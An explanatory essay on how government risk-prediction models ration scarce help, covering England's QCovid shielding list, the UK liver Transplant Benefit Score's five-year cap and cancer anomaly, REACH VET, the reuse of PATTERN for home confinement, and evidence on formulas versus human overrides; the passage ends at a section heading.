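# Government prediction systems that decide who gets emergency help or protection

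## How a risk score comes to ration help

Triage means ranking people for help when there is not enough for all who need it at once. In an emergency department, a nurse sends a man with chest pain ahead of a man with a sprained wrist who arrived earlier. Governments face the same problem with intensive-care beds, donated organs, police protection and ambulances, and many public bodies now use predictive models for part of the ranking. A predictive model is a formula that uses a person's records to estimate how likely they are to suffer a specified harm within a specified time. The estimate, given as a number or category, is called a risk score.

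There are older ways to order a queue. First come, first served needs only one fact about each person, which anybody in the queue can check, but it takes no account of need. A fixed rule can give equal priority to everyone with a qualifying condition, such as a transplanted organ. A clinician can consider whatever they see, hear and ask about during an examination, including things nobody wrote down, but examinations are slow, and two clinicians may well rank the same patients differently. A model combines dozens of recorded facts, each with a weight that its developers estimated from past cases. The same record always yields the same score, and a computer can score millions of people in one run, but facts missing from the record cannot affect the score.

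Agencies ration help in much the same way however the ranking is produced. They serve the highest-ranked category first, then the next, until the supply runs out. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, call this hierarchical prioritisation. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, 80 patients in its top category and 40 in the second. All 80 get a bed, and the 40 compete for the remaining 20, so each has a 50% chance if nothing else separates them. Anyone ranked lower gets no bed. If one more patient enters the top category, the chance for each of the 40 falls to 47.5%, while the 80 are unaffected. Moon and Guha show that when two social groups are distributed differently across the categories, the ratio between their chances can grow without limit as the supply shrinks, even if the agency treats everyone within a category identically. An error in the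 ranking matters most near the point where the supply runs out.

### From a record to an action

A risk score starts with records an agency already holds, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and police reports. Developers choose what outcome the model should predict, then fit it to old records where that outcome is known. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, calls this outcome the target variable and points out that the right choice is not always obvious. His example is an employer who wants software to find good employees and must first decide whether a good employee is one who sells the most or one who is never late.

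The model then turns a new person's record into a score. The score affects that person only if somebody has set a threshold, the score at which the treatment a person receives changes, and attached a recommendation to each side of it, such as admit or wait, or a police patrol or a phone call. The recommendation goes to an operator, the official, police officer, clinician or dispatcher who acts on the score. If the operator departs from the recommendation, that is called an override. Sign-off is the recorded human approval that formally turns a score into a decision. The decision is then carried out, for example by giving the person a hospital bed or sending an officer to their home.

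Not every system has all of these links. Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguishes fully automatic decisions, such as a spam filter removing a message, from partly automatic ones, such as a bank employee deciding on a loan after looking at a credit assessment. A system that officially has a human operator can fall anywhere between the two.

A risk score predicts what will probably happen. People must still choose the threshold for giving help and decide what to do once someone crosses it, and no amount of data will settle those choices. A label such as "high risk" blurs this distinction because it combines a probability with a suggested response. Two hospitals could accept the same scores and reasonably act on them differently because one has more beds. A high risk score also doesn't show that treatment would help. A patient may be very likely to die and have nothing to gain from intensive care,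 and a model that predicts only deaths cannot distinguish that patient from one whom intensive care would save.

### QCovid: a model that widened protection

England used a risk score to ration help in February 2021, with a model called QCovid. The government had been advising the people at highest risk from covid-19 to "shield", which meant staying at home and avoiding face-to-face contact. The first shielding list came from a fixed rule. On 18 March 2020 the UK's four chief medical officers decided which medical conditions would qualify, and NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, compiled 870,000 names in two days, according to Civil Service World's *NAO finds government struggled with data needed to build shielding list*. Doctors added more, and the National Audit Office's *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown* (2021) puts the total at 2.2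 million by 7 May. The hospital data used for the list were seven weeks out of date and lacked detail. Merrifield's *Data lowdown* reports that these and other problems led the government to advise 126,000 people to shield unnecessarily.

England's Chief Medical Officer had meanwhile commissioned a model called QCovid. Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020), in *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, fitted it to the records of 6.08 million adults, of whom 4,384 died of covid-19 between 24 January and 30 April 2020, and tested it on another 2.17 million. The *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm* lists 40 inputs, including age, sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, body mass index and 33 medical conditions and treatments. QCovid used these to estimate the probability that a person would catch covid-19 and die of it within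 about three months, and the probability that they would catch it and be admitted to hospital.

The outcome "catch it and die" depends on both how exposed a person is and how frail they are. Clift and colleagues could not separate the two, because in early 2020 hardly anyone outside hospital got a test. They also warned that some of the frailest people had been shielding during the study, so the model might underestimate their risk. In general, a group that an agency has already been protecting looks safer in the records than it would be without protection.

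For the national exercise, NHS Digital ran the model on data from seven national datasets. It did not score people already on the list, people under 19 or over 100, or people whom a clinician had already taken off the list or assessed as at low or medium risk. In the research data, 19 percent of people had no recorded ethnicity and 15 percent had no body mass index, and the researchers filled these gaps with several plausible values estimated from the rest of the record. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* instead replaced a missing body mass index with 31, and a missing ethnicity or sex with whichever carried the highest risk. Only a missing postcode got an average value. NHS Digital expected this to overstate some people's risk and preferred that to leaving them out. The preference is easy to defend, but it means that a step that looks like data cleaning involved a choice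 about whom to protect.

The Chief Medical Officer, in consultation with senior clinicians, set the threshold at either an absolute risk of 0.5 percent of catching covid-19 and dying, or a relative risk of 10, meaning ten times the risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. Clift and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old Black African man with type 2 diabetes and a body mass index of 27.7. His absolute risk is about 0.11 percent and his relative risk is 10.84, so he meets the threshold only because it includes relative risk. Clift and colleagues did not prescribe a threshold themselves because, in their view, the choice depends on the purpose, the available resources and the ethical framework.

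To act quickly and spare general practitioners the work, NHS Digital put people straight onto the list, without doctors approving each name before the letters went out. Clinicians could review and remove people only afterwards, although Clift and colleagues had written that their equations "supplement clinical decision making and do not replace it". This was tolerable because a mistaken inclusion did fairly little harm. Some healthy women were added because they had once had diabetes in pregnancy, but they could ask their doctor to take them off, the shielding advice was voluntary, and they kept their earlier vaccination. Practices could also look up patients who had scored below the threshold and add them by hand.

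About 1.7 million people joined the list this way, and it stood at 3.8 million by the end of the month, according to NHS England's *Shielding and protecting the most vulnerable*. About 820,000 of them got a vaccine sooner because they were on the list. NHS England's letter to doctors, *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), moved those under 65 to the top of cohort 6, the sixth group in the national vaccination order; people over 70 should already have had their offer. People added to the list were also advised to shield until 31 March and given access to support. In a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the group Clinically Vulnerable Families described the list as a kind of passport, over the course of the pandemic, to working from home, sick pay for those who could not, food and medicine deliveries, and priority supermarket slots.

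A government can give advice to any number of people, but vaccine doses were scarce in February 2021, so vaccinating the newly listed sooner meant that others in cohort 6 waited longer. It still seems fair to call this a widening of protection, since the model identified people who were not covered by the list of conditions because their risk came from several factors together.

### Why a useful model is wrong about most people it flags

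QCovid could include people generously, but a police force with forty spare officers has to be more selective. In an invented case, police score 100,000 people who have reported threats, and attackers will kill 30 of them within a year if nobody steps in. The base rate, or how common the outcome is among everyone scored, is therefore 0.03 percent. The model flags 24 of the 30 and 10 percent of everyone else.

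The six people it leaves out are missed cases, or false negatives, meaning people scored as low risk who then suffer the outcome. The model also flags 10 percent of the other 99,970 people, which is 9,997. These are false alarms, or false positives, meaning people scored as high risk who would not have suffered the outcome. So the model flags 10,021 people, of whom 24 would have died.

24 ÷ 10,021 ≈ 0.24 percent

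More than 99 in every 100 flags are false alarms, and six people die whom the model had put in the safe group. The model is still useful. If the police can watch about 10,000 people and pick them at random, they will cover three of the 30 on average. With the model they cover 24. A flagged person is in about 36 times as much danger as an unflagged one. Most flags are false alarms because the outcome is so rare that even a small share of the people who are safe will far outnumber the few who are not. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a model. This one classifies 90 percent of people correctly, while a model that protected no one because it flagged nobody would classify 99.97 percent correctly.

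QCovid's figures follow the same pattern. Clift and colleagues tested it on 2.17 million people, of whom 1,722 died of covid-19 in the first 97 days. The table is derived from their counts, with people ranked by absolute risk of death.

| Share of people flagged | Deaths among them | Missed deaths | Share of flagged people who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 708 | 1,014 | 3.3 percent |
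| Top 2 percent | 971 | 751 | 2.2 percent |
| Top 5 percent | 1,304 | 418 | 1.2 percent |
| Top 10 percent | 1,493 | 229 | 0.7 percent |
| Top 20 percent | 1,619 | 103 | 0.4 percent |

The 0.5 percent threshold falls close to the second row. Moving down the table means fewer missed deaths but more false alarms, and each additional percent of people includes steadily fewer deaths, from 708 in the first percent to five in the twentieth. These numbers probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, because the test patients came from the same database as those used to build it. A later validation study quoted by Medical Brief found 65.9 percent of men's deaths and 71.7 percent of women's in the top 5 percent, compared with the 75.7 percent that Clift and colleagues had reported for both sexes together.

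False alarms are harder to count when the help works. If the police protect a flagged woman and nobody attacks her, no one can tell from the records whether she would have been attacked without protection.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the outcome happens. About 2 in 100 of the people it puts at 2 percent will suffer the outcome. In the invented case, the flagged group's risk is exactly 0.24 percent, so operators who read a flag as "this person will be killed" will nearly always be wrong. Another model could rank the same people in the same order but give the flagged group a risk of 20 percent, which would badly mislead anyone who took the number at face value.

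A score can also lose its calibration over time while still ranking people well. When Clift and colleagues tested QCovid again on data from May and June 2020, it put people in much the same order of danger, but its highest predicted risks of death no longer matched the deaths that occurred. The researchers had expected absolute risks to change with the infection rate, and recalibrating the score corrected the mismatch. Such drift doesn't affect an agency that helps the 500 people at the top of a list, because it uses only the order. But if an agency helps everybody above a fixed probability, as England did, the same threshold will pick out a different set of people as the predictions drift.

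Public bodies use these scores for several kinds of help. Health services rank patients for hospital and intensive-care beds, and transplant services score people waiting for a donated liver. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to grade the danger to women who report violence by a partner. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses REACH VET to identify veterans at high risk of suicide. Some ambulance services use software that analyses live emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest.

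## Who decides before anyone is scored

Other people settle most of what a risk score can do for someone before a nurse or police officer sees it. They choose the outcome the model predicts, how far ahead it looks, which records supply its weights, where the threshold lies, and how much help is available. Later, somebody else may use the same score for a purpose its developers never considered. An operator handling one case can't change any of this. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) describes the design stage as a series of translations, in which need becomes a predicted cost and risk becomes a probability, and points out that each involves a choice of values as well as technique.

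In public services the choices tend to fall to these people:

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | A clinical committee or an agency; for some justice tools, the legislature | A short statement of aims in a policy document |
| Time horizon | The developers, often according to how many years of data they have | A sentence in a technical paper |
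| Data | The agency's analysts, or the vendor if the agency buys its model | A list of inputs, less often their weights or gaps |
| Threshold | Agency management or a senior official | Sometimes the number, rarely the reasons |
| Capacity | Ministers and legislators, through budgets | The budget, without its effect on who gets help |
| Reuse | A minister or agency head, often by memo | An announcement, if there is one |

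### The Transplant Benefit Score

The UK's scheme for allocating livers shows how much can turn on the outcome and the horizon. Before 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe, each donated liver went to a transplant centre according to where the donor was, and the centre chose a patient by estimated need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, replaced this with a national list for livers from donors who had died by brain-stem criteria. A few small groups come first, above all "super-urgent" patients. Most other adults are then ranked by a number called the Transplant Benefit Score:

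score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years without a transplant

Two statistical models calculate the two terms from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Expected survival over five years is the sum of the patient's chances of being alive on each day of that period. Survival beyond five years isn't counted, so a patient who is certain to be alive on the last day gets the full five years, whether she then lives six more months or sixty more years.

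The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of a liver, and the transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the surgeon and the patient can turn the liver down, but the centre can accept it only for the named patient. So a surgeon who thinks another patient on the ward needs the liver more can refuse the offer but can't give the liver to that other patient.

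According to the same policy, a temporary working unit began comparing ways of offering livers in November 2013. It was told to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later it recommended transplant benefit. The Liver Advisory Group, a committee that advises NHS Blood and Transplant, then wrote the policy, which an internal governance group reviews every year. According to the policy, its principles are also discussed at annual meetings with patient groups. The people responsible for the formula are on a clinical committee that a patient probably wouldn't have heard of.

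### What five years leaves out

Take an invented pair of patients waiting for the same liver.

| | Without transplant, within five years | With transplant, within five years | Score | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 3.5 years | 4.7 years | 1.2 years | 25 years |
| Older patient | 1.5 years | 4.2 years | 2.7 years | 8 years |

The older patient's score is more than twice as high, so the older patient gets the liver, even though the younger patient stood to gain 17 more years over a lifetime than the older one. This would happen even if both models were perfectly accurate, because the score doesn't count years of life gained after a cutoff.

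This ranking has a decent defence. The formula compares a transplant today with no transplant ever, but the younger patient's actual alternative is a transplant later. She is expected to live 3.5 of the next five years even without surgery, so she has a fair chance of being alive when another liver becomes available, and then both patients live. This defence holds only if the second liver arrives while she is still well enough to benefit from it. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told BBC News that his younger patients visibly deteriorate while they wait, that this jeopardises their eventual operation, and that some die before they get a transplant.

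The committee chose the five-year cap because of the data available. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the developers' explanation that data for this length of follow-up "were readily available" and data for longer follow-up were not. It also quotes a patient group that objected through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group wrote that the cap understated the years younger patients stood to gain, and that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else, while children and small adults had priority for small livers. The cap remained in the scheme when it launched in 2018 and after it was revised in 2022.

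It also weakens the argument for ranking by benefit at all. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a new liver is roughly 4.5 years for most groups. The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from this nearly constant figure, so survival without a transplant decides the order. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. The older system also tried to estimate this need, using a simpler formula called UKELD based on a few blood markers.

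Simulations in the United States disagree about how much is gained by ranking patients by their expected benefit from a transplant. *Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation* proposed a very similar five-year score and estimated that it would save over 2,000 life-years a year. Later modelling, described in the University of Miami's *Liver Transplants*, found that average survival in the five years after transplant would rise only from 4.19 to 4.24 years. It also predicted fewer transplants and up to 400 more deaths a year on the waiting list.

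### What happened to younger patients

Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2024 modelling study that tested the effect of age by applying the score to 1,808 people with chronic liver disease. Doctors at Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed these patients over two decades, and the study used synthetic data for the score's remaining inputs. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill on average, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups. Yet the median benefit score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger.

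Nearly all of that gap came from the second term. Median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, it was 1,599 and 1,573 days, a difference of less than a month. An older patient could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means urgent disease. The comparable American and European systems did not rank by age in this way. The study shows how the formula treats two equally sick people, but it can't show how many younger patients died as a result.

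Waiting times also shifted against younger patients. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap between younger patients and the over-60s has since widened to 156 days. Narayanan and colleagues describe the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who was waiting for a transplant, which the Financial Times investigated in November 2023. She learned of the score by accident and found that her own liver doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She worked out the effect of age from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team.

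*National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, a 2018 notice from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, told patients to expect a letter and listed age, blood results and time on the waiting list among the factors that would count. Patients checking those factors for unfairness would not have learned that the score counted survival only up to five years, and a longer list of factors would not have shown it either.

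NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, defended the scheme to BBC News, saying that the first duty is to prevent deaths on the waiting list and to "transplant those who are most in need". That aim is reasonable, but it differs from the one in the organisation's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, which promises the liver to whoever will benefit most. NHS Blood and Transplant also disputed a Birmingham liver specialist's claim that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority. It replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes.

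Those figures refute "impossible", but they don't show whether younger patients are at a disadvantage. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 2,389 transplants from offers to named patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer between March 2018 and September 2025, or about 320 a year. At that rate, the 133 were roughly one in seven. Whether that is low depends on how many of the people waiting were under 40 and how ill they were.

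The record on deaths also does not clearly support either side. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of newly listed adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, over a period that includes the pandemic, and survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The 2024 study attributes lower short-term mortality on the list to the scheme, along with death rates that no longer differ by age. If older patients used to die more often while waiting, then some of what younger patients lost was an earlier advantage. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group".

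### Cancer, and who could correct the formula

The cancer problem came from the data. The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, using two different sources, but the score ranked all the patients together. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to The Lancet by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, showed that if two patients were identical except that one had cancer, the one with cancer had the longer predicted survival without a transplant, and so the lower score. For roughly the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They add that reading either model's coefficients could not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when someone ran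 both models on the same patients.

Some of the difference between the groups is real. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a published reply by Raj and colleagues, who argue that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports American data consistent with this. Over five years, most patients with liver cancer gained between 0.12 and 1.96 years from a transplant, while most patients without it gained between 2.48 and 3.45. But a low average benefit for cancer patients can't justify a formula that predicts a longer life for a patient when cancer is added to her record.

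Three changes made away from the bedside affected who was near the top of the list. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models on 4 October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models, although the factor was statistically significant. Earlier, in September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which for eight days altered how many patients appeared in the ranking.

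The age problem went to a formal review of the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS). The charities' joint submission, PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), asked for more weight on years gained beyond the five-year cap, now that longer follow-up exists. PSC Support's later reply, *NLOS*, describes the draft report, which came out in September 2025. The report recommended that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, that the measure of need should include quality of life, and that patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores. It also proposed an appeals process. PSC Support criticized the failure to implement earlier adjustments, which had been agreed more than five years before.

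NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers, who receive the recommendations according to British Liver Trust, have the final say. The review was complete by the start of 2026. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Lancet letter, and Lisa Mumford to lead its implementation. The policy in force since October 2025 is still based on transplant benefit. A flaw that a patient group described in 2015 therefore remained uncorrected more than ten years later, although the scheme's critics say its developers were doing their best to save lives.

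### REACH VET: a threshold that follows capacity

The threshold in the liver scheme changes with each donor, but the managers of REACH VET fixed theirs in advance. REACH VET is a suicide-prevention programme that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) launched nationally in 2017. Each month a model scores VA patients' risk of suicide, and the programme flags the top 0.1 percent at each medical facility. A local coordinator gives the names to the veterans' clinicians, who review the veterans' care and contact them.

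The threshold limits each facility's list to about 0.1 percent of its patients so that staff can follow up with everyone on it. A facility with 50,000 patients gets about 50 names, and one with 5,000 gets about five. But the risk needed to make the list then varies by facility, so a veteran who gets a call in one city might not get one in another with the same score. Flagging everyone above a fixed probability would treat equal scores the same everywhere, but it would leave some clinics with more names than they could follow up.

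*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment Suicide Risk Modeling Clinical Program* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared flagged veterans with patients just below the threshold, before and after the programme began. Flagged veterans completed more outpatient appointments, and more of them had new safety plans. They also had fewer psychiatric admissions, emergency visits and recorded suicide attempts. There was no significant effect on deaths over six months. Suicide is rare even in this group, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but the programme has not yet been shown to reduce suicide deaths, which are what the model predicts.

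In 2024 the journalist Aaron Glantz reported for the Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women, that the model gave extra weight to some groups of men, such as those who were divorced or widowed, but to no group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both important risk factors for women veterans. This can happen without anyone intending it, because most VA patients and most of those who die by suicide are men, so a model can perform well overall but poorly for women. In 2025 the VA introduced REACH VET 2.0, which includes both factors. Since the programme flags a fixed share of patients, each woman added to the list because of the new factors displaces another veteran.

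### How scarcity changes the meaning of a ranking

Choices about capacity look like matters for the finance department, but they alter what a ranking does to people. Moon and Guha compare hierarchical prioritisation, the rule in the earlier example of 100 hospital beds, with weighted prioritisation, which guarantees each category a share of the supply. With B places to give and a weight w for each category, category i gets

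places for category i = B × (w of category i ÷ sum of all weights)

Both rules can be compared using shelter data from a large North American city, with families given priority over single adults. Refugees in the shelters are more likely than other people to be in families. When only 5 percent of the shelter population can get housing, strict ranking gives refugees a 5.5 percent chance and everyone else 4.4 percent. An official would see a gap of about one percentage point, while someone who isn't a refugee would see that refugees have a 26 percent better chance. With weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, the relative gap shrinks to 13 percent.

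A budget change can also alter the relative gap between two groups without altering the absolute gap. Suppose one group has a 40 percent chance of help and another has 1 percent. If a small budget increase adds one percentage point to each, the difference is still 39 points, but the first group's chance falls from 40 times the second's to about 20 times. Reversing the increase would restore the 40-fold gap, which is why Moon and Guha object to officials who expect a ranking tool to let them do "more with less".

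Moon and Guha's model is deliberately simple. The weights in the shelter example are arbitrary, places left over in one category go unused, and the comparison doesn't measure who needed housing most. Weighting narrows the gap by taking places from families, which a city might have good reasons to refuse. Moon and Guha argue that the disparities follow from policy choices that somebody should take responsibility for, but they don't reject prioritisation itself.

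The liver scheme uses both methods. Super-urgent patients come first, as in a strict hierarchy. Among the livers that then reach ordinary adult patients, a random draw sends about 10 percent to people with "variant syndromes", conditions that the usual severity measures assess poorly. The rest go to patients with chronic liver disease or cancer. Of 4,910 livers in the ninety-month review, 491 went to the variant group's pathway. The 10 percent share is a weight in Moon and Guha's sense, and it protects a minority from being outranked every time. It also determines how many livers are allocated by benefit score.

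### PATTERN: a score with a second job

In the First Step Act of 2018, the US Congress required a risk assessment tool for federal prisoners, and the Department of Justice published one, called PATTERN, the following year. PATTERN estimates how likely a prisoner is to be arrested again or returned to custody within three years of release, and sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Its original purpose was to help decide who could earn an earlier transfer out of prison by taking part in programmes. Prisoners in either the minimum or low category could qualify for this transfer.

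On 26 March 2020, with covid-19 spreading in prisons, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to give some prisoners priority for home confinement. The considerations in his memo included age, medical vulnerability, conduct in prison and the PATTERN score. Anyone above minimum risk would not get priority. The threshold between "minimum" and "low" risk had mattered little for earning time credits, but it now helped to determine who stayed in a crowded prison during an epidemic.

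Using PATTERN was attractive because the Bureau held well over 100,000 people and had to move quickly, and because the public had an interest in who went home. Older prisoners also tend to get lower PATTERN scores, so the scores tended to favor people whose age put them in greater danger from the virus. But the scores didn't track the danger from existing illness. PATTERN was never meant to estimate the chance of dying of covid-19, and a 45-year-old with severe lung disease could lose priority because his arrest record put him in the low category. Behavior over three years at liberty is also a poor guide to behavior during a few months of monitored confinement at home.

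Barr's memo was public, so the reuse was too, but the threshold was harder to follow. *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* (ProPublica, 2020) reported that an unpublished Bureau document had redrawn the risk categories so that fewer prisoners would count as minimum risk. A prisoner could have lost minimum-risk status even though his record and points had stayed the same.

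### Should governments use such models at all?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that cases like these have a common cause. "Predictive optimisation" is the paper's term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction.

1. Agencies justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
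2. An accurate prediction may still lead to a bad decision, because it doesn't tell anyone what an intervention would change.
3. Developers can rarely measure what they care about, so they predict something nearby. Survival within five years stands in for years of life gained.
4. The people in the data differ from the people the model will score, as the liver scheme's cancer patients may have done.
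5. Social outcomes such as crime are hard to predict for individuals, however much data there is.
6. Adjusting the model can't fully repair unequal performance between groups, since the causes often lie outside it.
7. Letting people contest decisions properly takes staff and time, which eats into the promised efficiency.
8. People change their behaviour once they know what a score rewards, and the predictions get worse.
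9. So the usual justification fails on its own terms, and the burden of proof belongs with whoever wants to deploy the system.

They found these problems in all eight of the consequential applications they examined, and concluded that redesign would not easily remove them. The conclusion in step 9 is about who must prove what, which is more modest than a ban, and it is stronger for some applications than others. When three of them wrote with Wang about liver transplants, they accepted that health outcomes are much easier to predict than crime, and that thousands of patients competing for a scarce organ need some principled system of ranking. They saw no obvious case for getting rid of the algorithm. They suggested better data, a deliberate correction to the age balance of recipients or, as a less attractive option, dropping age from the formula.

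The reply to this argument starts from the shortage of livers. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the liver list in spring 2025, and each liver can go to a few of them at most. Any way of choosing among them requires deciding which outcome matters, how far ahead to look and how sick a patient must be. A doctor who picks a patient on instinct makes these decisions too, usually without writing them down. Rejecting the model would leave the decisions in place and make them harder to find. The patient group of 2015 could object to the five-year cap because it was in a document, and Meredith could test the formula by typing in a different age, which nobody can do with a consultant's judgement. Narayanan and colleagues concede much of this. They say that doctors used to make such choices without much formal reasoning or accountability, and that automation forced committees to state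 their criteria.

They also worry that stated criteria tend to omit considerations that are awkward to quantify, such as giving some preference to patients born with their disease, even though many people hold these views and no one has argued against them. Adding up years of life is easy, but no committee wants to set the penalty for a patient who drank. This is a fair criticism of how committees behave, but it isn't obviously an argument for leaving the decision to a doctor's discretion, since a doctor may also apply a penalty for drinking without telling the patient.

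The reply is weak because it assumes that people can change a choice if they can see it. The five-year cap remained for a decade although it was visible. A doctor with discretion can make an exception the same day, and her mistakes are confined to one hospital, while a mistake in a national formula affects every patient on the list until a committee meets and somebody reprograms the system. Transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. PSC Support calls this "a lifeline" for some of its patients because it lets doctors compensate for the scores, and wants the arrangement to stay until a new national scheme has been shown not to disadvantage them.

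## The case for treating the score as final

Doctors who compensate for a transplant score assume that they know something the formula leaves out. Sometimes they do, but a large body of research suggests that people who overrule a good formula usually make things worse. An agency could use that research to tell its operators to follow the score, and the argument would go like this:

1. Statistical predictions are on average at least as accurate as expert judgement.
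2. Operators who override a score do worse on average than the score would have done.
3. Equal treatment requires that like cases get like answers, which a formula guarantees and a group of officials doesn't.
4. In an emergency, time spent deliberating costs lives.
5. So operators should rarely or never depart from the score.

A lot depends on whether the conclusion is "rarely" or "never".

### Formulas against experts

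The research goes back to *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He collected studies in which clinicians and a formula predicted the same thing about the same people. Between 16 and 20 studies qualified, depending on how strict one was, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better (Meehl, quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

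In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were roughly equal. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that meeting the person gives an expert an advantage.

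These studies compare two ways of combining facts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as thinking the facts over informally, sometimes in discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as following a fixed procedure such as an equation. A nurse can be the best person to notice that a patient is confused. But the finding is that once she has recorded the confusion, an equation will usually combine it with the patient's age and blood pressure at least as well as she would.

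Research on bail also supports relying on the score. US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by guessing who will miss court. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) found that a short points system could have halved the number of defendants who had to pay bail, with almost the same rate of missed court dates. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports that following a more complex model's recommendations could cut the jail population by 42 percent without increasing missed court dates. Judges gave too much weight to defendants' current charge and too little to their prior record.

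So the first premise is well supported, provided that somebody has tested the formula on the people it will rank. In the liver scheme's formula, having cancer raised a patient's predicted survival, and general findings about formulas would not have helped the patients it passed over.

### What happens when judges override

A formula could be better than judges working alone and still be worse than judges who have seen its score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests this in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where bail judges receive two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, which they often override. The law gives the judges one aim, to minimise misconduct before trial (missing a court date or getting arrested again) while releasing most defendants.

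A judge might override simply because she wants to release more people, which says nothing about her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the score had chosen the same number

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 126 of them, or 18 percent, commit misconduct. If 112, or 16 percent, of the 700 people with the lowest scores would have committed misconduct, her discretion raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done, but the city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient judges release the kind of people whom strict judges detain. The researchers could therefore estimate the missing outcomes from the lenient judges'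 cases.

On average, overriding the score raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random choices.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the score. Their experience and politics were similar to their colleagues', though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the score about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably came from how they used information outside the score. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges also read too much into an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent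 offence while on release.

This is strong evidence against casual overrides, but it comes from one city and concerns a decision with a single legal aim. It also measures each judge's good and bad overrides together, so it can't show that any particular kind is worthless.

### Is a person with a score better than either alone?

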